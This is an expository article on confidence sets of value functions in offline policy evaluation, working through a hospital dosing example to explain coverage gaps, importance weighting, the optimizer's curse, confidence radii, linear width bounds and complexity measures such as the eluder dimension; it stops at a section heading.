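# Confidence sets of value functions in offline evaluation and decision-making

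## Why logged data leave the value of some actions open

Offline evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records collected while a different rule was in use. Hospitals, schools, advertisers and robot builders use it when a live trial of the new rule would be slow, costly or risky. But each record shows only the outcome of the action taken, so many theories about the alternatives can fit the records equally well and still predict different outcomes. A confidence set of value functions contains all the theories that fit, so an analyst can find the highest and lowest predictions among them instead of relying on a single one.

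### A trial with a missing dose

Suppose a hospital has given a new drug to 2,000 patients, 1,000 at dose 1 and 1,000 at dose 2. Of the patients who received dose 1, 40% recovered, and of those who received dose 2, 50% recovered. The hospital wants to know how well dose 4 would work, but no patient has received it. A recovery counts as 1 and a failure to recover as 0, so the average outcome for any dose lies between 0 and 1.

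The 2,000 records are the logged data. Each one contains a situation (the patient), an action (the dose) and a reward (the outcome), and the analyst cannot add more records. A policy is a possibly random rule for choosing actions. The logging policy is the rule used to choose the actions in the records, which here was to give dose 1 or dose 2 with equal probability. The target policy is the rule the hospital wants to evaluate, such as "give everyone dose 4".

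A value function gives the expected reward of each action in each situation. The patients in this example are interchangeable, so the value function is a recovery rate for each dose. When decisions follow one another, as in a course of treatment, it gives the expected total reward from that point on. The policy value is the average total reward a policy would earn if the hospital used it. Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that much of the theory concentrates on value functions because an analyst who has the target policy's value function can get the policy value by simple averaging. For example, a policy that tosses a coin between doses 1 and 2 has an estimated value of 0.45.

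For dose 4 there is nothing to average, so the analyst has to bring in a function class, the collection of candidate value functions worth considering. If the class holds only straight lines, exactly one of them passes through both averages. It rises by 0.10 per unit of dose and predicts 0.70 at dose 4. Now let the class include curves with one bend:

$$f(d) = 0.4 + 0.1(d-1) + c\,(d-1)(d-2)$$

The last term is zero at doses 1 and 2, so every value of $c$ fits the two averages exactly. At dose 4 the prediction is $0.7 + 6c$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on $c$.

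| Candidate | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line ($c = 0$) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bends down ($c \approx -0.117$) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Bends up ($c = 0.05$) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The second row is realistic, since a drug can help in small amounts and poison in large ones. The prediction of 0.70 assumes realizability, which means that the true value function is in the function class, and we cannot tell from two averages whether the true function is a straight line.

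In 2006 the political scientists King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, put a ceiling on this kind of disagreement. Take two functions that agree at some point $x^*$ in the data and whose slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$. At another point $x$ they can differ by at most

$$(L_1 + L_2)\,|x - x^*|$$

The maximum possible difference between two functions that agree near the data grows with distance from the data. If slopes can be up to 0.25 per unit of dose in either direction, two functions that agree at dose 2 can be 1.0 apart at dose 4. Plausible models may differ by less, but a good fit near the data does not rule out a difference that large. King and Zeng conclude that, because "some questions cannot be answered from some data sets", searching for a better model is futile here without better data or better theory.

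### Noise and missing coverage

Two different things make the hospital unsure about dose 4, and it helps to keep them apart.

The first is sampling noise. Another 1,000 patients on dose 2 would probably not recover at exactly 50%; the usual 95% margin is about 3 percentage points either way. The straight line magnifies this error because its prediction at dose 4 is three times the dose 2 average minus twice the dose 1 average. The 95% interval around 0.70 therefore runs from about 0.59 to 0.81. With 100,000 patients on each of the two doses, the interval would shrink to between 0.69 and 0.71.

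That narrow interval is correct only if the line is correct. The curves in the table would fit the larger data set just as well, and their predictions would still range from 0 to 1. This second doubt comes from missing coverage. Coverage is how well the logged data represent the situations and actions that a given policy would lead to, so it depends on both the data set and the policy. The same 2,000 records cover "always dose 2" very well and "always dose 4" not at all.

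Economists have long distinguished statistical problems, which fade as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which remain however much data of the same kind arrives. Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* takes this distinction from Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed imagining that the analyst already had unlimited observations and asking what would remain unknown. The identified set consists of the value functions that would still be consistent with unlimited logged data. For one-bend curves in the dose example, that set still spans the whole range at dose 4.

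Such gaps are common. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that many working systems follow fixed rules that never take some actions in some situations. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) point out in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that a film or music service with a large catalogue may give only a small percentage of its items any chance of being shown.

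### Reweighting the records

There is a way to evaluate a target policy without a function class. Importance weighting reuses the logged rewards, but counts each record more or less heavily according to how much more or less often the target policy would have taken the same action:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in record $i$, $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the target policy takes the recorded action $a_i$ in situation $x_i$, and $\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the same probability under the logging policy.

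Suppose a target policy gives dose 2 to 80% of patients and dose 1 to the rest. Each dose 2 record gets weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each dose 1 record gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With these weights, the 500 recoveries on dose 2 and the 400 on dose 1 total 800 + 160 = 960, and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.48. This is the right answer, and the calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the dose curve. The estimate is correct on average whenever the logging policy gives a positive probability to every action the target policy might take.

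The condition fails for "always dose 4". No record contains dose 4, so every record gets weight zero and the estimate is 0, whether the drug cures everyone at that dose or nobody. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in general, the estimate leaves out exactly the expected reward of the actions the logging policy never takes. This error is a bias that even unlimited data does not reduce.

Zero is also an arbitrary number to fill in. Suppose the hospital keeps the same records but scores a recovery as 0 and a failure as −1. Doses 1 and 2 now have values of −0.6 and −0.5, and dose 4, still filled in as 0, appears to be the best treatment. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues with rewards between −1 and 0, a learner with infinite data may return a policy worth −0.7 when one worth −0.1 is available.

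Something similar can happen in intensive care. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, a study of sepsis treatment, considers a policy of never treating critical patients. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so the records of those who died under treatment get weights near zero. Most of the negative rewards therefore drop out of the sum, and the policy scores well. The formula also needs the logging probabilities, which are unknown when doctors chose the treatments.

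A very small logging probability also makes the estimate unstable. If the logging policy gave some dose to one patient in 1,000, the weight for "always give this dose" is 1,000. A log of 2,000 patients would include about two who got the dose, and each recovery among them would raise the estimate by 0.5.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study centred on online ad placement, separates uncertainty due to poor coverage from uncertainty due to sampling noise, and gives an interval for each. It drops the records with extreme weights, then adds the least and the most that the poorly explored part could contribute. Consider the policy "half the patients get dose 2, half get dose 4". The dose 2 records have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so the estimate is 500/2,000 = 0.25. The average weight is 0.5, which means that half of the policy's decisions fall outside the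 log. Those decisions could add anything from 0 to 0.5, so the coverage interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The noise interval then widens each end by a few hundredths. Collecting more data in the same way narrows the noise interval, but narrowing the coverage interval requires a change in how the data are collected.

An analyst who cannot collect new data may prefer to consider only actions that appear in the log. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, restricted its policy to treatment intensities that already occurred in the patient records. This is safe, but Sachdeva and colleagues observe that it rules out the best action whenever the log lacks it, even if the log is full of similar actions in similar situations. Records of two thousand patients on doses 1 and 2 surely contain some information about dose 3. To use that information,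 the analyst again needs a function class, and may be tempted to fit one function and believe it.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

The usual next step is to choose the action with the highest estimate. Even when each estimate is right on average, the chosen action's estimate is too high on average, because an action is more likely to be chosen when random error has raised its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of one, but the highest estimate averages 0.85. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists other names for the effect, including post-decision surprise, and classes it as a case of regression to the mean.

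The effect is worst for actions with few records. Suppose the true cure rates are 50% for treatment A and 40% for treatment B, and the log holds 1,000 patients who took A but only five who took B. A's observed cure rate will be very close to 0.50. B's can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and it beats A's whenever three or more of the five patients recover, which happens 32% of the time. In those cases, B's observed rate averages 0.66, against a true rate of 0.40. If 1,000 patients had taken B as well, B would wrongly appear better than A about three times in a million.

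B's average is too low about as often as it is too high. When it is too low, nobody chooses B and the error does no harm, so the errors that affect the result are all in B's favour.

More data does not help if it all concerns A. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* for a case with two actions whose true values are 1 and 0, where each reward carries random noise with a standard deviation of one. The bad action appears in the log only once, and every other entry is the good action. Half the time the good action's average falls below 1, and at least 15% of the time the bad action's single reward reaches 1 or more. These events are independent, so the chance that the bad action has the higher average and is wrongly chosen is at least 0.075. Each wrong choice loses 1 in value, so the expected regret, the value lost by not using the best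 available policy, is at least 0.075 however long the log grows. It settles near 0.16, the chance that one noisy reward of the bad action exceeds 1.

An analyst can badly misjudge an action's value even with unlimited, noise-free data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which treatment levels are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises steadily to a peak and then falls to 0 at level 1, but the analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is an outcome of 1 at level 0.9, the line has slope 0.95, so the analyst picks level 1 and expects 0.95, when the true outcome is 0. The line's mean squared error is only about 0.03, because its large errors are confined to the top tenth of the range, which contains the chosen level. Realizability fails here because no line through the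 origin matches the true outcome function. Fitting a second line on separate data would not reveal the error, since the two lines would be identical.

Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the gain. Of these, 53 used a model to evaluate the gain, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range in published work. The published gains can still be real. After seeing the critique, one of the original teams produced estimates that do not depend on an outcome model, and those established real gains.

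Importance weighting on fresh records removes the selection problem for actions the log covers, and Bastani and colleagues recommend it where feasible. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) warns that if the analyst refits only the outcome model on separate records and keeps a policy chosen on the old ones, that policy's score still contains the noise that favoured it. Importance weighting cannot estimate the value of dose 4, because neither the old nor the fresh records include it.

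Steier (2025), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises analysts with poor coverage to report intervals instead of single estimates and to delay deployment until more data arrive. An interval is useful because a decision rarely needs the exact value. If every value function the hospital is willing to consider gave dose 4 a value above 0.55, dose 4 would beat the 0.50 that dose 2 achieves even in the worst case, and the width of the range would hardly matter. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the 0.70 within it is no reason to prescribe dose 4. The hospital therefore needs to determine how good or bad dose 4 could be, given its 2,000 records, and whether that is enough to act on.

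## Building the confidence set and computing its bounds

To find out how good or bad dose 4 could be, the hospital must first decide which value functions fit its 2,000 records well enough to count as possible. The usual measure of fit is mean squared error, the average squared gap between the reward a function predicts and the reward in the record. For $n$ records it is

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,a_i)-r_i\bigr)^2$$

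The confidence set contains every function in the class $\mathcal F$ whose mean squared error is at most $\beta$ above the smallest error that any function in the class achieves:

$$\mathcal F_\beta = \Bigl\{ f \in \mathcal F : \hat R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal F} \hat R(g) + \beta \Bigr\}$$

The number $\beta$ is the radius. For a given action in a given situation, the upper bound is the highest prediction by any function in the set, the lower bound is the lowest, and the width is the difference between them. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) uses these bounds for one-step decisions, where an action earns its reward at once and does not affect later situations.

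In the simplest case there is only one action and one kind of patient, so a value function is a single number $v$. Its excess error, the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds the minimum, is $(v-\bar r)^2$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The confidence set is $\bar r \pm \sqrt\beta$, an ordinary confidence interval, as the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) point out. If the log has no records of the action, every $v$ fits equally well, so the set excludes none of them.

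### Straight lines through two doses

If the class consists of straight lines, each line is determined by its values at doses 1 and 2. We can write these values as $0.40+u$ and $0.50+v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the line's deviations from the observed recovery rates. Half the patients took each dose, so the line's excess error is $(u^2+v^2)/2$. With a radius of 0.0008, a line belongs to the confidence set when $u^2+v^2 \le 0.0016$, or when the point $(u,v)$ lies within 0.04 of the origin. The bounds are therefore [0.36, 0.44] at dose 1 and [0.46, 0.54] at dose 2.

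From dose 2 to dose 4 a line rises by twice as much as it rose from dose 1 to dose 2:

$$f(4) = f(2) + 2\,[f(2)-f(1)] = 3f(2) - 2f(1) = 0.70 + 3v - 2u$$

The largest value of $3v-2u$ for $(u,v)$ within 0.04 of the origin is $0.04\sqrt{3^2+2^2} = 0.04\sqrt{13} \approx 0.144$. The bounds at dose 4 are therefore about [0.556, 0.844], which is $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ times as wide as the bounds at either logged dose.

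The line that reaches 0.844 at dose 4 passes through 0.378 at dose 1 and 0.533 at dose 2. Combining the ends of the two separate intervals would give the wrong bound. The line through 0.36 at dose 1 and 0.54 at dose 2 predicts 0.90 at dose 4, but its excess error is 0.0016, twice the radius, so it is not in the set.

A radius of 0.0008 suits this data set because the observed recovery rates have standard errors of about 0.016. If the true curve is a line, the set will contain it in about 96% of trials of this size. The set's interval at dose 4 is wider than the 95% interval for the prediction at that dose alone (0.59 to 0.81), because the set's bounds hold for all doses at once.

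If the true curve is a line, the hospital can conclude that it is higher at dose 4 than at dose 2, because even the lowest prediction for dose 4, 0.556, is above the highest prediction for dose 2.

### How large the radius must be

For lines and two doses, we can get the radius $\beta$ from textbook statistics. Other classes need a more general argument. Suppose the class has $N$ functions and the true value function $f^*$ is one of them. The hospital wants the confidence set to contain $f^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The set excludes $f^*$ only if some other function happens, by chance, to fit the records better than $f^*$ by more than $\beta$. So $\beta$ has to exceed the largest advantage in fit that another function could plausibly gain by chance.

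Compare some function $f$ with $f^*$ on record $i$. Write $d_i$ for the difference between their predictions, $f(x_i,a_i)-f^*(x_i,a_i)$, and $e_i$ for the noise in the reward, $r_i - f^*(x_i,a_i)$. The difference between their squared errors is

$$Y_i = (d_i - e_i)^2 - e_i^2 = d_i^2 - 2d_i e_i$$

The noise averages zero, so $Y_i$ averages $d_i^2$, and $f$ has the larger error on average. Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2012), in *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards*, add that when rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the variance of $Y_i$ is at most four times its average. A function very close to the truth therefore has a small expected disadvantage, but the variance that could reverse it in a sample is correspondingly small.

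The next step uses Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random terms can stray from its expected total, even if each action depended on earlier outcomes. With this inequality, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that for any single $f$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^n d_i^2 \;-\; 8\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

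Squares are never negative, so $f$ can beat $f^*$ in total squared error by at most $8\ln(1/\delta)$. To cover all $N$ functions at once, allow each a failure probability of $\delta/N$. These add up to at most $\delta$, and the allowance grows to $8\ln(N/\delta)$. It now applies to the best-fitting function too, whichever one that turns out to be. Dividing by $n$ turns total error into mean error and gives a sufficient radius:

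$$\beta = \frac{8\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

The same inequality also limits how far the other functions in the set can be from $f^*$. A function in the set has a total loss at most $8\ln(N/\delta)$ above that of $f^*$, so half its total squared distance from $f^*$ is at most $16\ln(N/\delta)$. Its average squared distance over the $n$ records is therefore at most $32\ln(N/\delta)/n$.

Doubling the number of records halves the radius, while making the class much larger increases it only modestly. With $\delta = 0.05$, going from a thousand candidate functions to a million raises $\ln(N/\delta)$ from 9.9 to 16.8. For an infinite class, the proof uses a finite grid of functions that includes one close to every member of the class. A linear class with $p$ adjustable weights needs a grid whose size grows exponentially in $p$, so the logarithm becomes roughly $p\ln n$.

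The constant 8 is far larger than necessary for the dose data. With a thousand candidate curves and 2,000 patients, it gives a radius of 0.040, which would allow errors of 0.28 in the recovery rate at a logged dose. A more direct calculation gives a smaller constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random quantities, implies that $e^{-2Y_i}$ averages at most 1. The product of these terms over all records then also averages at most 1, so it exceeds $N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/N$. A radius of $\ln(N/\delta)/(2n)$ is therefore enough. For the dose data, this radius is 0.0025, which reduces the largest possible error at a logged dose to 0.07.

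In their experiments, Foster and colleagues tried eight values of the radius and reported the best one for each data set, instead of relying on the theoretical constant. They could do this because their data sets contained the reward of every action, which a hospital with only its own log does not have.

### Why the set uses excess error

An analyst who kept every function whose mean squared error is below a fixed ceiling would need to know the noise level in advance to set that ceiling, because even the true function has a large error when outcomes are noisy. In the dose example, each outcome is 0 or 1 and the true recovery rates are near one half, so the true function's mean squared error is about 0.245.

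Knowing it would not be enough, because the true function's error also changes from sample to sample. If the true rates are 0.40 and 0.50, the standard deviation of this error is about 0.0015, nearly twice the radius of 0.0008. An error limit high enough to keep the true function in the set would also admit many poor functions. The excess error is less noisy because it is the difference between two functions' errors, so the term $e_i^2$, which appears in both, cancels. The remaining noise is proportional to the distance between the functions.

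As a result, the radius can shrink like $1/n$, whereas a margin on raw error can shrink only like $1/\sqrt n$. With 2,000 records, $1/n$ is 0.0005 and $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.022. Predictions at a logged action differ by about the square root of the radius, so halving that difference takes four times as many records if the set is defined by excess error and sixteen times as many if it is defined by raw error. Agarwal and colleagues describe the $1/n$ radius as the main technical advance of their analysis. It depends on realizability, meaning that the function class contains the true function, because otherwise the set cannot contain it at any radius.

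### Linear classes and the width formula

The calculation for lines extends to any linear class, which is a set of functions of the form $f(x,a) = \theta^\top\phi(x,a)$. Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a known list of $p$ numbers, called features, that describe the situation $x$ and the action $a$, and $\theta$ is a list of weights. For the dose lines, the features of dose $d$ are $(1, d)$ and the weights are the intercept and the slope.

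Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, show that the excess error of a weight vector $\theta$ depends only on its distance from the least-squares estimate $\hat\theta$:

$$\hat R(\theta) - \hat R(\hat\theta) = (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta-\hat\theta), \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(x_i,a_i)\,\phi(x_i,a_i)^\top$$

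The matrix $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix of the logged features, without subtraction of their mean. The weight vectors with excess error up to $\beta$ fill an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$, which is long in directions where the logged features are small and short where they are large. (Li, Ma and Srebro also study sets of other shapes.)

To get the bounds for a new action with features $\phi$, stretch the ellipsoid into a ball by setting $w = \Sigma^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)$. The prediction becomes $\hat\theta^\top\phi + w^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi$, and the length of $w$ is at most $\sqrt\beta$. The prediction is highest when $w$ points in the same direction as $\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi$ and lowest when it points in the opposite direction, so the bounds are

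$$\hat\theta^\top\phi \;\pm\; \sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$$

The width is twice the term after the $\pm$ sign. For a straight line, the quantity under the second root has a simple form:

$$\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi = 1 + \frac{(d-\bar d)^2}{s^2}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average of the logged doses and $s^2$ is their variance. In the hospital's log, $\bar d = 1.5$ and $s^2 = 0.25$.

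| Dose | Best line | $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.422 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.460 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.511 | 0.689 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 26 | 0.556 | 0.844 |

The quantity measures how far a new action lies from the logged ones, relative to how much the logged ones vary. Dose 4 is 2.5 units, or five standard deviations, from the average dose. The width grows with the square root of the quantity, so dose 4's width is $\sqrt{26/2} = \sqrt{13}$ times the width at a logged dose, as found above. The same idea applies with many features. For each principal direction of the data, the formula divides the square of the new action's component by the average squared size of the logged features in that direction.

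At the opposite extreme, each action has its own feature, so records of one action don't help estimate the value of another. Then $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ equals $n/n_a$, where $n_a$ is the number of records of action $a$. Since the radius shrinks like $1/n$, the width shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_a}$, as it does for an ordinary average.

To bound a policy's value, the analyst should average the features before applying the formula. A policy that chooses dose 1 or 2 with equal probability has average features $(1, 1.5)$, so its value lies within 0.028 of 0.45. Averaging the two doses' separate bounds would give a margin of 0.04, which is valid but too wide, because no line in the set differs from the estimates by 0.04 in the same direction at both doses.

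The formula cannot be used for the one-bend curves. They have a third feature, and the two logged doses cannot determine three weights, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the bounds at dose 4 are still 0 and 1. A common fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$. This in effect assumes that the weights are not too large, and the resulting width at dose 4 depends more on the multiple the analyst picked than on the data from the 2,000 patients.

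### Searching a general class

For regression trees and other flexible classes, the upper bound has no closed formula. It is still defined as the highest value $f(x,a)$ can take while the excess error is at most $\beta$. But standard software fits functions to data and does not maximise one prediction under a limit on the excess error.

Foster and colleagues found a way to solve the problem with ordinary weighted least squares. They add one invented record for the action in question, with a reward that no real record could have. For the upper bound this reward is 2, and for the lower bound it is −1. A heavier weight on the invented record pulls the fitted prediction further towards the impossible reward and worsens the fit to the real data. The search looks for the weight at which the fit has worsened by exactly the radius:

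1. Fit the function class to the real records and note the minimum error.
2. Choose a range of weights for the invented record, from zero to a value that is certainly large enough.
3. Refit with the weight in the middle of the range, and compute the error on the real records only.
4. If that error has risen by the radius or more, continue with the lower half of the range. Otherwise continue with the upper half.
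5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions at the two ends of the range differ by less than the desired precision, and report the prediction at the upper end.

We can check the method on the dose lines, where we know the answer. We give the invented record the weight of some number of patients, all with an outcome of 2 at dose 4, and start with a range from 0 to 20.

| Weight, in patients | Prediction at dose 4 | Rise in error on the real records | Compared with 0.0008 |
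|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.968 | 0.00277 | too heavy |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.00086 | too heavy |
| 5 | 0.779 | 0.00024 | too light |
| 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.00051 | too light |
| 8.75 | 0.833 | 0.00068 | too light |

The search converges on a weight of about 9.6 patients and a prediction of 0.844, the same upper bound as before.

The invented reward is 2, which is outside the possible range, because a record's pull on the prediction in least squares is proportional to the gap between its reward and the prediction. A reward of 2 keeps this gap at least 1. If the invented reward were 1, the pull would vanish as the prediction approached 1, and the search might need very large weights.

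The method needs few refits if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. The number of refits then grows like $\log(1/\alpha)$ for a precision of $\alpha$. Foster and colleagues prove that the search takes at most $\log_2\bigl((2-z_0)^3/\alpha^2\bigr)$ halvings, where $z_0$ is the best fit's prediction. With $z_0 = 0.70$, this means at most 15 refits for a precision of 0.01 and 22 for a precision of 0.001, plus two to start the search.

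Convexity ensures that the search over weights cannot skip the point where the excess error equals the radius. In a convex class, the smallest error on the real records among functions that predict $z$ at dose 4 is a convex function of $z$. As the weight grows, the fit therefore moves steadily away from the minimum of this function, and the excess error rises without jumps.

If the class is not convex, the search can skip the curve that gives the correct bound. Suppose the class contains only three curves, which predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at dose 4 and have excess errors of 0, 0.0007 and 0.0009. With a radius of 0.0008, the correct upper bound is 0.8. But as the weight grows, the best fit changes from the first curve to the third without selecting the second at any weight, because the third is much closer to the invented reward than the second and has only slightly more error. The search therefore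 returns 0.9.

For non-convex classes, Foster and colleagues use a slower technique from earlier work, which needs on the order of $1/\alpha$ refits to reach precision $\alpha$. This is roughly a hundred refits for a precision of 0.01 and a thousand for 0.001. Classes of regression trees and neural networks of a fixed size are generally non-convex.

The earlier work, *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017), gives an algorithm that queries the cost of a possible label only when well-fitting functions disagree about it. The final version requires each function to fit well at the current stage of learning and to have fitted well at every earlier stage. Because of these conditions, the number of regressions grows like $Kn^5$ for $n$ examples and $K$ labels. This growth is polynomial, but too fast for the algorithm to be practical as written.

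The faster search must still be run separately for every action, every situation and each of the two bounds, so a thousand patients and ten treatments would need 20,000 searches. In their experiments with boosted regression trees, Foster and colleagues therefore fixed the tree structure after one full fit and re-optimised only the leaf predictions, which has a closed-form solution. This explores only part of the class, so the computed range can be too narrow.

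In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) replaced the exact refits with small incremental updates and compared several learning methods on more than 500 data sets. The method based on these bounds performed best overall, with a greedy method that ignores uncertainty a close second. These results are weaker evidence about bounds for a fixed log, because the learners in these tests could correct a bad bound by trying the action.

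Foster and colleagues also measured how fast the widths shrank as their learner gathered data. On a letter-recognition data set, the width at the chosen action fell roughly like $n^{-1/3}$. On a noisier version of that data set and on a set of web-search rankings, it fell like $n^{-1/2}$, the rate the theory gives for a repeated action. These are again widths at actions the learner went on to take, not at actions missing from the log.

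### How far functions that agree on the data can disagree elsewhere

The radius guarantees that functions in the set are close to the truth on the logged actions. How much they can differ on other actions depends on the class, but the size of the class doesn't predict this well. Suppose a drug comes in 1,000 doses, and the class contains one function where no dose works and 1,000 functions where exactly one dose works, a different dose for each function. The logarithm of the class size is only 6.9, so the radius can be small. Yet if the logged data cover 999 doses and none of them works, the value of the last dose could still be 0 or 1.

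Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure this property. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every new action could still be a surprise. The version in Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, fixes a true function $f^*$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Action $a_i$ counts as a possible surprise if some function $f_i$ in the class satisfies

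$$|f_i(a_i)-f^*(a_i)| > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j<i}\bigl(f_i(a_j)-f^*(a_j)\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

The function $f_i$ agrees closely with the true function on all the earlier actions and disagrees on the new one. The full definition takes the worst case over the true function and over all larger tolerances. In the class with at most one working dose, each of the 1,000 doses can be one where a function disagrees with the truth after agreeing on all the earlier doses, so the eluder dimension is 1,000.

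The order of the actions matters. Suppose instead that a dose works if it is at or above some unknown threshold, and that no dose actually works. Someone who tries the doses from the lowest upwards can be surprised at every step, but if they start with the highest dose and see it fail, they know that all the others fail too. The eluder dimension is again 1,000, because it describes the least informative order.

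For linear classes with $p$ features, the eluder dimension is at most about $p\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Two exact values would fix a line, but the definition allows small errors, which grow with distance, as they did between dose 2 and dose 4. The logarithm accounts for that growth. Passing a linear function through a curve, as logistic regression does, multiplies the limit by the squared ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its gentlest, so the limit becomes useless if the curve has a flat part. Li and colleagues prove that for a single neural network unit that outputs zero below a threshold, the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, because observations in the flat region reveal almost nothing about the slope elsewhere.

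*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses a quantity related to the eluder dimension to bound how long uncertainty can persist over a sequence of actions. This kind of bound helps a learner who keeps trying actions, because each surprise adds a record that reduces later surprises. It is much less useful to an analyst with a finished log, because a small eluder dimension limits how many surprises a sequence can contain, but the next one could still occur at the dose the hospital is considering.

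The disagreement coefficient uses an average over situations instead of the worst sequence. The idea goes back to Kenneth Alexander in 1987, and Steve Hanneke named it in 2007 in work on active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. For each $r$, the disputed share is the share of situations where the truth differs from at least one function that disagrees with it on at most a share $r$ of situations. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the disputed share to $r$ across values of $r$.

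For example, suppose a drug works for patients whose severity score is above 0.5, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Functions that are wrong about at most a share $r$ of patients have thresholds between $0.5-r$ and $0.5+r$. These functions disagree only on patients with scores in that range, a share of $2r$, so the coefficient is 2. In the class with at most one working dose, each function is wrong about one dose in a thousand, but for every dose there are functions that disagree. The coefficient is 1,000, an instance of the worst case described in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024).

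In offline evaluation, the patients in the log may differ from those the target policy would affect. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) extends the coefficient to this case by measuring closeness on one population and disagreement on another. In its example, the true threshold is 0, logged scores are spread evenly between −½ and ½, and new scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The coefficient drops from 2 to 1 because a smaller share of the new patients is near the threshold. If the new scores were instead spread evenly within 0.1 of the threshold, the coefficient would rise to 10.

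These examples involve yes-or-no predictions. For value functions, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, ask how often at least one function within root-mean-square distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth is off by more than $\Delta$. Their coefficient is the largest value of that probability times $\Delta^2/\varepsilon^2$. For linear classes, it never exceeds the number of features. The dose lines reach this limit. A line with a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ in the log can be off by up to $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ at either dose, which gives a coefficient of 2.

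A coefficient of 2 describes only doses 1 and 2, because closeness and disagreement are both measured at the logged doses. To judge dose 4, the hospital needs the largest possible ratio of a function's squared error at dose 4 to its average squared error in the log. For lines this ratio is 26, the value of $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ in the table. For logs whose actions are chosen uniformly at random, Foster, Agarwal and colleagues call the largest such ratio over all situations and actions the surprise bound. If the hospital had given each of the four doses to 500 patients, the ratio at dose 4 would be 2.8 for lines and 3.8 for one-bend curves. With its actual log, the ratio for one-bend curves has no upper limit.

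## Bounds for actions that were never taken

Even unlimited records of doses 1 and 2 would leave many recovery rates possible at dose 4. Economists use the term partial identification for working with such a range instead of a single number. The analyst states an assumption about the value function. The functions that satisfy the assumption and match the records form the identified set, and their lowest and highest predictions for dose 4 are the bounds. A stronger assumption leaves fewer functions in the set and can narrow the bounds.

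### From no assumption to a straight line

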